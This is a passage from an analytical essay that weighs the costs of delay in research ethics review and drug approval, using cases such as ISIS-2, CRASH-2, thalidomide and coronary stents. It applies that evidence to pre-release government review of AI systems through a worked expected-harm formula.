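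He first separates two sources of delay. *Procedural delay* is time lost to the review process itself, such as queues, paperwork and repeated submissions. *Substantive delay* is time researchers spend meeting a moral requirement, such as informed consent, that would bind them even if no committee existed. He therefore counts only procedural delay against regulation.

The ISIS-2 figure has a serious problem as a measure of deaths caused by ethics boards. The trial was already running, not waiting eight months for a board's approval, and it ran slowly because few American patients joined. Collins attributed the low enrollment to the consent process. If patients were owed that process, the deaths do not count against the boards.

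But patients were probably not owed all of it. Hunter allows that the American rules may have been too strict, and four pages is a lot for someone with chest pain to read. Longer forms may not inform people better, either. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed Whitney's later book, describes an experiment in which people who read a short form scored twice as high on a comprehension test as people who read a long one. Any time the American trial lost to the excess length was procedural, because the extra length wasn't morally required. The rest of the eight months was substantive, but no one has a way to tell how much of the delay was of each kind.

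Hunter's distinction affects who is to blame for the deaths, but not how many people died. On the counterfactual account, the American rule may still have harmed patients, since without it American doctors might well have asked as casually as British ones did. Hunter replies, in effect, that they shouldn't have asked so casually. That is a reason to think the delay was justified, but not that it left nobody worse off.

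Hunter next points out that counts based on single trials pick out the successes. Many trials find that a treatment doesn't work, and he says that delaying one of those causes no deaths. This is a sound objection to multiplying the ISIS-2 figure by the number of trials held up each year, but not to the count for ISIS-2 itself, because that trial did succeed. The same issue arises in estimating the harm from delaying AI systems for review. Counting only the products that turned out well will give a large total, but a fair average has to include the ones that proved useless or dangerous.

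The objection Hunter considers most important is that researchers work on other studies while they wait for review, so the total amount of research stays roughly the same and presumably saves about as many lives. Review takes up some of their time, but he thinks much of the work it requires is useful or would have been necessary anyway.

This is persuasive for a laboratory with more good projects than staff. If ten studies look equally promising and the laboratory has staff for only five, a 77-day wait on one does very little harm, because everyone moves to the next. Christie's estimate of 60 deaths therefore looks much less secure, even though the 70 days of delay behind it really were procedural.

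The argument fails when one particular result is urgent. A team waiting to test a vaccine during an epidemic can write up an older study in the meantime, but that won't help the people who catch the disease. Other work is also no substitute when each step depends on the last, as when a drug has to pass a small trial before a large one can begin. The argument hardly applies to ISIS-2, whose staff were answering a telephone line 24 hours a day to enrol patients, not waiting for permission. Slow recruitment meant they had to keep the line open for longer.

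An AI system that is ready for release is closer to the urgent case. During the two-week hold on the scan-reading tool, the developer's engineers can work on the next version, so the hold may barely slow AI progress overall. But that does not help the woman whose tumour the tool would have found on 1 March.

Peter Pronovost's study of a simple hygiene checklist is a better example of procedural delay than ISIS-2. Pronovost, a doctor, had nurses in Michigan intensive care units remind doctors to follow the checklist. A federal office halted the study and demanded consent from every patient, doctor and nurse, although many of the patients were unconscious. The office relented about six months later, after journalists and politicians took up the case, and the checklist saved about 1,500 lives over the course of the study, according to Astral Codex Ten. Nobody knows how many people died because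 of the halt, but it is hard to name a moral requirement that it served, and intensive care patients could not wait for it to end.

Hunter ends by accepting that some lives may be lost to delays that have no moral justification. He wants the procedural parts of review to be as quick as possible and would abolish reviews of the same study by several committees.

### Asking for consent in an emergency

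The deaths attributed to the delay in ISIS-2 would have been among future patients, and their number depends on a chain of assumptions. Asking for consent can also delay treatment for the patients in a trial, and researchers have measured that delay directly.

*Effect of consent rituals on mortality in emergency care research* (Roberts, Prieto-Merino and colleagues, 2011) combined findings from two large trials. In CRASH-1, which tested steroids on adults with head injuries, getting consent delayed treatment by an average of 1.2 hours. CRASH-2 tested tranexamic acid, which reduces bleeding, on people with severe injuries, and found that the drug works less well the later a patient gets it. From these findings, the researchers argued that about a sixth of the patients in CRASH-2 missed the chance to benefit, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Red tape for clinical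 trial consent can be lethal, experts say* (2011). They concluded that asking for consent is unethical when the delay could weaken or hide a treatment's effect.

The sixth was calculated by applying the hour's delay, which was measured in one trial, to patients in another. It still requires far fewer assumptions than the 6,538.

T. L. Zutlevics, who chaired an ethics committee in Adelaide, objected that the argument relies on hindsight. Tranexamic acid turned out to work, but if it had been harmful, patients whose relatives took an hour to sign would have been better off. Roberts and colleagues replied to Zutlevics, to Epstein and Wilson (2011), and to other critics that a delay can hide a harmful effect as well as a good one. CRASH-1, for example, had found that steroids, which doctors had used for more than 30 years, made patients with head injuries more likely to die.

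That reply shows that delay makes a trial less informative whatever the drug does, but it doesn't answer Zutlevics's point about the patients themselves, who are better off getting a harmful drug late. But CRASH-1 is a counterexample to Hunter's claim that delaying an unsuccessful trial causes no deaths. Until someone ran the trial, doctors kept giving steroids to people with head injuries, and some of those people died as a result.

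Epstein and Wilson agreed that consent in an emergency is a ritual that does little for a patient's autonomy, but they feared that drug companies would take advantage if consent were no longer required. Roberts and colleagues answered that ethics committees, not gravely ill people and their distressed relatives, should protect patients from bad trials.

Some delays are shorter. Duke Health described research in which enrolling heart attack patients in trials of clot-dissolving drugs delayed treatment by about eight minutes. A doctor there estimated that each hour of delay leads to 1.6 more deaths per 1,000 patients, so eight minutes would lead to about one more death per 5,000.

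More recent evidence also suggests that CRASH-2 was a special case. Hariri, Louie and colleagues (2025), in *Research without prior consent procedure and intervention effect on mortality*, compared 59 critical care trials that enrolled patients before asking for consent with 264 that asked first. The trials that enrolled patients first assigned them a treatment a median of 3 hours after they became eligible, compared with 11 hours in the others, and recruited about twice as fast. The researchers expected treatments to save more lives in those faster trials but found no such difference. On their measure, where 1 means that treatments did equally well in both kinds of trial, the result was 1.05, with a margin of error from 0.83 to 1.34.

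That margin is wide enough to hide a real effect, and the two groups of trials differed in size, quality and the illnesses they studied. Most of the trials studied sepsis, and very few studied injuries. Hariri and colleagues' finding is therefore a good reason not to assume that every hour spent on consent leads to deaths, though it doesn't refute the argument about bleeding patients.

It may be possible to avoid most of the delay without giving up consent. *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* describes brain-imaging research in which doctors scanned patients at once and asked them or their relatives for consent within seven days. Of 291 eligible patients, the families of only five refused. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* found that 81 per cent of 32 survivors and relatives from a cardiac arrest trial supported such arrangements,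 though most of them had already agreed to follow-up research and were probably inclined to approve. If asking afterwards is morally sufficient, much of the time trials spend getting consent in advance is only procedural delay.

### How long the boards take now

Silberman and Kahn (2011) reviewed 52 studies of the time and money researchers spend on review by American ethics boards. They found that boards do impose burdens that protect nobody, but that the evidence was too limited to show how large those burdens are. The one exception was research at several hospitals, where having several local boards review the same study was likely to be burdensome. Different boards sometimes asked for contradictory changes to identical plans.

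The US government has since revised its rules, in 2018, to require most federally funded studies at several sites to use a single board. Min-Fu Tsan, who defends the present system, says this has ended the delays. Pearce (2026), in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, argues that ethics delays still cause vastly more deaths than they prevent. He would let terminally ill patients decide for themselves which trials to risk. In *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, published in July 2026, he quotes research that found the single-board rule had often "shifted or even increased burden rather than reduced it". He also points out that the rule does not cover most trials run by industry.

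Pearce is right that the delays did not disappear, but some of his evidence covers delays other than ethics review. In one large study, the median time to approval by a central board was 216 days, counted from the first planning call, before the board had anything to read. Much of his evidence on deaths concerns how long regulators take to approve drugs. His most useful figure comes from a project that cut a board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. If the quicker reviews were as thorough, about 44 of the original 63 days were procedural.

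Other studies suggest that ethics review is often a minor part of the wait. *Bureaucracy stifles medical research in Britain* found that ethics approval was fairly straightforward in two of three trials, while permission from individual hospitals was complicated in all three. *Observational study highlights differences in IRB start up times* reports that American sites in nine trials took almost nine months to start, partly because of contracts. The later trials used central boards more often and got approval faster. In Europe, *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* found a median of one month in countries with centralised approval and two months elsewhere, a difference that could easily be chance. Approval in Hungary took more than two years, so no hospitals there could be recruited in time.

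There is no comparable count of the lives that boards save. Hunter cites a study of committees' decision letters, which suggests that most of the harms committees prevent are minor. But the letters don't cover anything researchers never proposed because they knew a committee would read it. The philosopher Alex John London told Undark that without the boards, researchers would be unlikely to write the same protocols and consent forms. A board's approval also isn't always worth waiting for. In 2009, government investigators sent three commercial boards a plan to test a fictitious and risky medical device, and one board approved it.

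Records of AI deployment reviews have the same two gaps. Nobody has published how the GPT-5.6 delay was divided among testing, repairs and waiting for officials. Without that breakdown, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay the government could have avoided while still running the same tests.

### When more waiting becomes wrong

Research ethics causes delays, but it also has rules about when researchers must stop withholding a treatment. These rules start from *equipoise*, genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. Equipoise is the usual justification for assigning patients at random, because a doctor who knows that one treatment is better would wrong the patients she randomly assigned to the other. Some ethicists require the individual doctor to be uncertain, while others require disagreement among experts as a group. The ISIS-2 trial relied on the individual doctor's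 judgment, admitting a patient only if the doctor responsible for him was uncertain whether he should have streptokinase or aspirin.

Equipoise also affects how to count the deaths, because delay is a foreseeable harm only if there is already some reason to expect the treatment to help more than it hurts. By 1985, combined results from earlier, smaller trials suggested that clot-dissolving drugs cut deaths by about a quarter, which is why researchers set up ISIS-2. A well-informed reviewer would have expected delay to cause some deaths, though not as many as the final results imply.

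The uncertainty shrinks as results come in, so a large trial usually has an independent committee that reviews them while the trial is running. The ISIS-2 committee did this about twice a year, while the doctors and most of the staff knew nothing of the results. It was instructed to speak up if it found "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that either drug was clearly right or clearly wrong for all patients or for some group of them.

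In January 1987 the committee told the organisers that streptokinase had clearly reduced hospital deaths among patients who joined the trial within four hours of the start of their pain. After that, doctors could enter such a patient only if they were still substantially uncertain about that patient's treatment. The committee kept the results for later arrivals confidential, and the trial continued. The final figures supported its decision. Streptokinase cut the odds of death by 35 per cent in patients who joined within four hours, by 16 per cent between five and twelve hours, and by 21 per cent after twelve hours.

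The committee demanded so much proof because early results can mislead. If researchers check a useless drug five times during a trial, and stop at any result that chance alone would produce one time in twenty, they will wrongly declare success about 14 per cent of the time. Results from small groups of patients can mislead just as badly. The ISIS-2 researchers divided their patients by star sign and found that aspirin seemed slightly harmful to those born under Gemini or Libra, and strikingly good for everyone else.

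These rules are hard to reconcile with the view that delay only withholds a benefit. A patient on a placebo is no worse off than before he joined the trial, and nobody caused his heart attack. Yet hardly anyone in medicine would dispute that a doctor would wrong him by keeping him on the placebo once the treatment was proven to work. Someone who thinks delay only withholds a benefit can answer that a doctor has a duty to her own patients that a regulator doesn't have to the public. That is a fair answer for most users of a new chatbot, but it is less convincing for a health regulator, whose whole purpose is to look after patients.

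The rules forbid waiting after the question has been settled. The June executive order sets a fixed limit of 30 days, whereas the ISIS-2 committee had to act once the evidence was strong enough. By the committee's standard, the hospital could switch on the scan-reading tool as soon as it passed its checks, instead of waiting eight more days for a signature.

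## What faster and slower drug approval has done

Drug regulators, like AI reviewers, delay finished products, whereas ethics committees delay research that may never help anyone. Drug regulators have also worked at very different speeds in different countries and decades, so economists have been able to compare the results.

### Two ways to be wrong

A *wrongful approval* releases a product that the reviewer should have held, and a *wrongful delay* holds one that the reviewer should have released. Lietzan (2019), in *Access Before Evidence and the Price of the FDA's New Drug Authorities*, counts useless drugs among the wrongful approvals, because a patient who takes one may put off a treatment that works. She adds that a regulator who asks for more evidence will approve fewer bad drugs and reject fewer good ones, but patients will wait longer for every drug. So many patients could die waiting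 even if the regulator judged almost every drug correctly.

The best-known case of wrongful approval is thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and was taken by many women for morning sickness. It damaged the limbs and organs of more than 10,000 children. In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The law then let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept sending the application back as incomplete. She worried about reports of nerve damage in adults and asked what the drug did in pregnancy. The link with birth defects became known only in November 1961. By then the company had given samples to American doctors, and at least 17 American children were born with the damage. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and in 1962 Congress began to require proof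 that a new drug works.

The FDA's delay in approving the Cypher stent was arguably wrongful. A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open, and Cypher was the first with a drug coating to stop the artery from narrowing again. It became available in Europe in April 2002 and in the United States a year later. In the main American trial, about 4 per cent of patients with Cypher needed a repeat procedure at the same spot within nine months, compared with about 17 per cent of those with a plain stent. At those rates, Cypher would have spared a repeat procedure for roughly 125 of every thousand Americans who received a plain stent during that year. The FDA was still waiting for the trial's results for the first half of the year, so its caution was reasonable. The six months after October 2002, when the agency's own advisers recommended approval, are harder to defend, though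 the FDA spent some of that time on questions about manufacturing.

A regulator that wants to avoid blame will lean towards delay, because the victims of its mistakes are visible only when it approves something bad. Newspapers printed photographs of the thalidomide children, but an American who had a second heart procedure in the winter of 2002 had no reason to think of the FDA, and no doctor could have told him whether he was one of the 125. The children whom Kelsey protected cannot be identified either.

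Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that the FDA gives "inordinate emphasis" to errors of commission (approving a harmful drug) over errors of omission (delaying or rejecting a beneficial one), and that its wish to avoid blame makes the bias worse. They also think the FDA is too averse to risks whose size is poorly known, and that it should instead favor drugs with such risks. If a drug of uncertain risk proves safe, patients can use it for decades, and if it proves dangerous, the regulator can take it off the market. This reasoning is sound for products that a regulator can recall in time, but withdrawing thalidomide did nothing for the children it had already harmed.

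### What a faster review was worth

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting review deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) uses the law to compare what patients and companies gained from faster approval with what patients lost in safety.

Philipson and Sun estimate that faster drug approval produced a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion in *social surplus*, which is the value of the drugs to patients beyond what they cost, plus the companies' profits. They put the loss from reduced safety at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion at most. Dahlmann, in *The value of lives lost and extended*, says this loss represents 55,600 years of life.

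Dividing the dollars by the years shows that the range in the loss comes from the value placed on a year of life, which varies from about $100,000 to $300,000. At the lower value, the gain equals 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, at least three times the loss. At the higher value, the low estimate of the gain, $18 billion, equals only 60,000 years, and the advantage almost disappears. The law still comes out ahead, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the dollar value of a year of life, which medical evidence cannot determine.

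The figure of 55,600 years is also not a firm maximum. The estimate attributes to faster reviews all the harm done by drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, which favors critics of the law. But it excludes drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings, even if they hurt many people before the warnings were added.

Dahlmann questions on moral grounds whether a year of life taken is worth the same as a year added. The law took years from some patients that they would probably have lived without it, and gave others years they would probably not have had. Anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it may say the two aren't equal. But the two groups were more alike than he implies, since most people who took the dangerous drugs were also ill, and many would have welcomed a faster review of some other drug. A patient who doesn't yet know which drug she will need has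 good reason to prefer the policy that saves more years.

### Approvals just before a deadline

The law gave the FDA deadlines, which are now six months for the most important drugs and ten months for most others. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in those last weeks had more safety problems later, including withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

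Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage occurs in the final stage of review, when officials settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage known risks. A hurried reviewer may approve the right drug with poor instructions. An agency might accept this, they explain, because everyone can see a missed deadline and Congress can punish it with a budget cut, whereas the harm from a hasty decision is uncertain and appears years later, if at all. This pressure favours approval, the opposite of what Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe, so an agency's bias evidently depends on who is watching it and what they are watching for.

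The evidence is disputed. Carpenter published an earlier version of the 2012 analysis in 2008 and had to correct it after the FDA found errors, although he said the agency's own records contained errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that, in the corrected figures, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, few enough for two or three mistakes in the records to matter. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli object that the 2012 analysis also contains clear errors and leaves out obvious confounding variables, which are other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. For example, a risky drug may raise difficult questions and so take until the deadline to review.

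Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern where no law sets a date. Approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. About a fifth of them come in the December surges, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), compared with a twelfth if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in the surges are associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs reviewed fastest. The explanation that risky drugs take longer to review is less convincing here, because a drug's chemistry doesn't depend on the time of year, but reviewers might still leave their most difficult files until the end of the year.

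These findings do not contradict Philipson's. Carpenter and colleagues say that deadlines may do more good than harm. The 1992 law also paid for more reviewers when it set the deadlines, and much of the benefit may have come from the extra reviewers.

### How long to test a heart stent

The most careful estimate of the right amount of testing comes from Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), a study of coronary stents from 2004 to 2013. In Europe, a private body certified that a stent was safe. The FDA also required evidence that it was effective, usually from a large randomized trial.

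European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average, while American doctors could choose among 11. Four-fifths of the European products never reached the United States, and those that did arrived ten months later. But 85 per cent of the stents with FDA approval had a published trial, compared with 20 per cent of those sold only in Europe. Trials of the FDA-approved stents averaged 1,313 patients, and trials of the Europe-only stents averaged 280.

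Grennan and Town tested whether the additional trials taught doctors anything useful by looking at stents that were already on sale in Europe while an American trial was under way. As the trial went on, European hospitals' use of these stents increased and became steadier. Neither happened with stents that had no American trial. This showed that European doctors were learning from the American tests. Grennan and Town estimate that the total benefit from stents in Europe would have fallen by 6.4 per cent if the United States had dropped its extra requirements.

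Grennan and Town then built a model of how much doctors learn from longer trials. If σ is the uncertainty about a stent's quality after T extra months of trials, then:

1/σ² = 1/σ_Q² + 1/σ_EU² + T/σ_A²

The first term on the right represents what doctors know about new stents in general, the second what the European tests add, and the third what the extra months add. Each extra month adds the same amount to 1/σ², so σ falls quickly at first and then slowly. But the stent reaches patients T months later, and the company pays about $1.6 million for each extra month, which may lead it to give up.

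The best policy was to test for 16 or 17 months beyond the European requirement. That would have raised European patients' benefit by 5 to 7 per cent, or by 2 to 3 per cent after accounting for what Europe was already learning from America. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. This finding conflicts with a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, which concluded that the law passed after thalidomide had left drug buyers worse off. However, Peltzman studied different products in a different period.

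In Grennan and Town's alternative calculations, the answer changes a lot with the circumstances. Where there are two figures, the lower one usually accounts for companies that give up because trials are expensive.

| Circumstances | Best extra testing (months) | Gain to patients |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated for stents | 16–17 | 5.2–6.7% |
| No stents on the market yet | 7–8 | 5.4–6.1% |
| New products half as uncertain | 1–5 | 0.1–0.2% |
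| New products twice as uncertain | 19 | 12.1–13.7% |
| Trials a fifth as informative | 0–1 | 0.0–0.1% |
| Trials five times as informative | 10–12 | 14.2–15.3% |

Long tests are worth most when new products vary greatly in quality and patients already have a decent alternative. They are worth almost nothing when they reveal little. Very informative tests can be shorter because they reveal a product's quality sooner.

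Grennan and Town found that doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use of stents, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened to the patient afterwards. If doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, the extra testing before release would be unnecessary and the total benefit could rise by up to 18 per cent. Grennan and Town also warn that their results do not show the effect of dropping safety tests, which both markets required throughout.

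### How sure a regulator should be

Grennan and Town ask how long to test a drug. Regulators must also decide how strong the results must be, and the usual standard is the same for every disease. In a typical trial, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argue that this chance should depend on how much patients would be harmed by approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one.

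An earlier version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. It assumes that a drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and that the two are equally likely beforehand. The expected cost of a trial is then:

½ × c₁ × (N × α + n) + ½ × c₂ × N × (β + γ × n)

N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each half of the trial. α is the chance of approving a useless drug, and β is the chance of rejecting one that works. c₁ is the harm per person from taking a useless drug, and c₂ is the harm per person from going without a good one. The last part, γ × n, is the harm from delay, which grows with n because each additional patient makes the trial longer. With γ set at 0.00004, the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each half does everyone with the disease 4 per cent of the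 harm that outright rejection would.

Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate both costs from American health statistics. For c₂, they add the year's deaths from the disease to the years people lived with disability because of it, then divide by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The result is near 0 for a trivial complaint and near 1 for a disease that quickly kills everyone who has it. The same calculation for the harmful effects of medical treatment gives a c₁ of 0.07. A computer can then find the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected cost.

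| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (c₂) | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Americans with the disease | about 23,000 | about 3.7 million |
| Patients in each half of the trial | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Acceptable chance of approving a useless drug | 27.9% | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer, so the usual 2.5 per cent is far too strict for the first and somewhat too lax for the second.

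The formula is even more permissive than those percentages suggest. To minimize expected harm, the regulator approves a drug whenever the trial result is at least c₁/c₂ times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. For pancreatic cancer that ratio is about a tenth, so if the drug had even odds of working before the trial, the regulator would approve it with only a 9 per cent chance of working afterwards. For prostate cancer the chance would have to be at least about 58 per cent.

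A post on the BMJ's blog called a lower hurdle for pancreatic cancer drugs a bad idea. One reason to distrust the 28 per cent figure is that the model counts the loss of a good drug (c₂) as the whole burden of the disease, as though the drug were a cure, while also assuming that a drug which works has only a small effect. If a real drug removed a tenth of the burden, c₂ would fall to about 0.07. Montazerhodjat and Lo give 4.5 per cent for a form of viral pneumonia with that severity and similar rarity, which is still looser than the usual standard but far below 28. The model also uses the same value for harm from side effects (c₁) for every disease, which makes cancer drugs look better than they should, since many are highly toxic.

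These objections don't refute the general point that a single standard of proof for all diseases doesn't account for how little people like Flanigan's six dying patients have to lose.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

Isakov and Lo also worked with Donald Berry and others on *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (December 2020), which simulated several kinds of trial under 504 combinations of assumptions. In one kind, a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the virus. By speeding up approval, a challenge trial could have prevented 1.1 million more infections and 8,000 more deaths in the United States than the next best design.

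That result held only if researchers could set the trial up quickly or the virus was spreading slowly. In most other cases, an *adaptive* trial, which can stop early or change course as results come in, did better. Any gain also depends on a vaccine that works and enough doses to use the extra time.

The supply of doses also limited what a faster review could have achieved. Pfizer and BioNTech asked the FDA for emergency authorization on 20 November 2020 and got it on 11 December, and roughly 40,000 Americans died of Covid-19 in those three weeks. Most of them would have died even if the FDA had authorized the vaccine on the first day, because the first week's shipment held about 2.9 million doses for a country of 330 million, and a dose took more than ten days to start protecting anyone. The main harm from the review was that every later dose may have arrived up to three weeks late. Even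 that is uncertain, because the factories kept working during the review and the doses they made were ready when it ended.

### Faster approval since 2025

ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) cites a study of the FDA's "breakthrough therapy" status by the economist Amitabh Chandra and colleagues, published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*. The status is meant to save time by giving companies closer advice from officials if a drug for a serious disease shows early promise. They found that it shortened the last stages of development by 23 per cent, with no sign that the drugs were less safe. If so, nearly a quarter of that time had been procedural delay.

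In June 2025 the FDA went much further and announced vouchers that would cut its review of selected drugs from the usual ten to twelve months to one or two. It chooses the drugs partly on criteria unrelated to how ill the patients are, such as domestic manufacturing. Isakov and colleagues' reasoning implies that these are the wrong criteria. Drugs approved this way have not been on sale long enough for anyone to know whether they are less safe, and Cohen and colleagues' results on the most hurried approvals are a reason to watch them closely.

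Others want the FDA to rely on foreign regulators. The Goldwater Institute's *Access Denied* (2025), a campaigning article, proposes that the FDA automatically approve drugs already cleared in countries with comparable standards unless the agency has compelling grounds to refuse. Its main example is domperidone, which patients with a paralysed stomach can get in other industrialized countries but not in the United States, where the FDA is concerned about the drug's effect on the heart. The proposal would remove much duplicated work. But stent makers ran their large trials because the FDA required them, and European patients benefited from the results. If every regulator relied on the others, companies would have less reason to run such trials.

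### From drugs to AI

Most of this evidence applies to an AI tool with one medical purpose. The scan-reading tool has a defined use and group of patients, and doctors can measure how many tumours it finds. A regulator could roughly estimate the harm from a missed tumour and from an unnecessary operation, then work out how long to test the tool and how good its results must be. The severity of the disease would matter as it does for drugs, so a tool that finds fast-growing cancers would deserve a quicker decision than one that spots cosmetic skin problems.

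It would be very hard to do the same for GPT-5.6. One customer uses it to find flaws in a hospital's computers and another to write advertisements, while a criminal may use it to break in. There is no single N, no one disease whose severity could represent the harm of waiting, and no measurement of whether the model "works". The drug studies also mostly count harm to people who took the drug, whereas much of the worry about GPT-5.6 concerns people who never used it.

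A drug or a stent also stays the same after approval. But developers repeatedly change a model's safeguards and behaviour, as OpenAI did during the June review, so test results can go out of date. An important drug stays useful for decades, while a rival may overtake a new model within months. A ten-month wait would use up a small part of a stent's useful life, but possibly all of a model's. But most AI reviews don't require recruiting patients, so they can be much shorter than drug trials.

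Learning after release could work better for AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see how people use it and switch it off the same day, which no stent maker can do. Grennan and Town's finding suggests that this helps only if somebody connects use with results. A developer's records may show that a user asked about a software flaw, but they seldom show whether he used it to steal from a hospital. Lietzan points out that approval also gives the FDA continuing authority over a company, including the power to demand new trials. The June executive order gave officials no comparable authority. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither it nor a government can recall them.

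The findings on deadlines probably apply best to AI review, because they concern officials' behavior more than drugs. A 30-day limit on government access may well cause a rush near the end, with the least attention going to the safeguards and instructions that come last. Officials could reduce that risk by hiring enough testers and letting a review run over for a stated reason. Finding out whether this helps will take many more reviews, since researchers still disagree about how to interpret data on 88 drugs.

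AI regulators may face less of the pressure that makes drug regulators too cautious. Thalidomide's victims had a distinctive injury that doctors could trace to one product. A hospital that loses its records to a hacker will rarely learn which model the hacker used, if any. An official may therefore never learn that he was wrong to approve a model, but he will hear from the company at once if he delays one.

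## When a longer review lowers expected harm

An official who hears mostly from the company can correct for that by writing down what a delay costs and what it prevents, in the same units, before deciding. The calculation needs six estimates:

- B is the average good that the system would do in each week after release, judged on the evidence available at review.
- t is the length of the review in weeks.
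- s is the share of that good that people still get during the review, through staged access.
- p is the chance that the system has a serious fault.
- d is the chance that the review finds the fault, if there is one, and that the developer fixes it before release.
- L is the loss if the developer releases the system with the fault in it.

A review lowers *expected harm*, the sum of possible harms each multiplied by its probability, if

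p × d × L > B × t × (1 − s)

The left side is the loss that the review prevents on average, and the right side is the benefit given up by waiting. Someone who believes that delay only withholds a benefit can still use the formula by giving the right side less weight.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI tool would spare patients ten weeks of serious illness for every week that hospitals use it (B = 10). A review would take two weeks (t = 2), and a few trial hospitals would provide a fifth of the benefit during that time (s = 0.2). The reviewer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the tool has a serious fault (p = 0.02) and a 50 per cent chance that the review would catch it (d = 0.5).

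If the fault would cause patients 5,000 weeks of illness, the review prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 50 weeks on average and adds 10 × 2 × 0.8 = 16 through delay, so it lowers expected harm. If the fault would cause 1,000 weeks, the review prevents only 10 on average and still adds 16, so immediate release is better.

The reviewer only has to judge whether p, the probability of a serious fault, is above or below the point where a longer review and an earlier release have equal expected harm. With L at 5,000, that point is 0.64 per cent, or about one in 156. Nobody can know p to a tenth of a per cent, but even if her estimate of 2 per cent is three times too high, the review is still worth doing.

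When L is 1,000, the answer can depend on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. A reviewer who weights a loss from release more than 1.6 times as heavily as an equal loss from waiting would still choose the review. Whether that weight is justified is an ethical question. If she states the weight separately instead of quietly raising p, other people can see it and dispute it.

### Mistakes in the estimates

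Critics of a delay often estimate B from a system that turned out well, which overstates the expected cost of the delay. Suppose ten tools look equally good when they come up for review, but four would save 25 weeks of illness a week and the other six would save none. B is then 10 for each tool, and a two-week hold has an expected cost of 10 × 2 × 0.8 = 16. If L is 3,000, the review prevents a loss of 30 on average, so it is the right choice. Someone who later calculates the cost from one of the four successes gets 25 × 2 × 0.8 = 40, which makes the review look like a mistake. Supporters of review make the same error when they take p and L from thalidomide.

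A developer may also be able to repair a fault after release. L is the harm the fault does each week, multiplied by the number of weeks before somebody stops it. A fault that causes patients 100 weeks of illness every week will cause 5,000 if it goes unnoticed for 50 weeks. If the developer monitors the tool closely and repairs it within ten weeks, the fault will cause at most 1,000, and the review in the example would cause more expected harm than it prevents. Good monitoring after release can therefore replace a review before it, provided the harm stops when the fault does. It can't do so when the harm is irreversible or has no known limit, as with some of the losses people fear from AI.

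Early airbags could kill people who sat badly or too close, and manufacturers corrected the designs after release. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite estimates that deploying airbags had killed 320 Americans by January 2009 and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 between 1975 and 2017. But that ratio of lives saved to deaths comes from a product that succeeded, and nobody reviewing the first airbags in the 1970s could have known it.

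A reviewer can also count a test that could not change her decision. Decision theorists measure a test by its *value of information*, which is how much better the reviewer can expect to do by choosing after she sees the result than by choosing now. In symbols:

V = Σ P(r) × max U(a | r) − max Σ P(r) × U(a | r)

Here r is a possible result, P(r) is its probability, a is an action such as release or hold, and U is how good that action would be if r were the result. In the first term she picks the best action for each result, while in the second she has to pick one action for all of them. If the same action is best for every result, the two terms are equal and the test has no value. V also leaves out the losses from waiting for the result, so even a test with some value may not be worth running.

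Suppose the developer has promised to deliver the tool on 15 March and the regulator does not intend to stop it. Another week of tests might find a fault, but d is zero for that week because nobody would act on the finding. d is also zero for tests that repeat the developer's own tests in the same way.

False alarms add to the expected harm from delay. If there is a one in ten chance that the review flags a sound tool and holds it for four more weeks, that harm rises by 0.1 × 4 × 8 = 3.2, from 16 to 19.2. With L at 5,000, the increase doesn't change the conclusion, but when the case for review is weaker, a reviewer who often raises false alarms could easily do more harm than good.

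### What staged access changes

The share s is a share of the benefit, not of the users. A developer that gives early access to the 5% of hospitals with the most cancer patients may preserve 20% of the benefit, while one that chooses customers for their size or connections may preserve very little.

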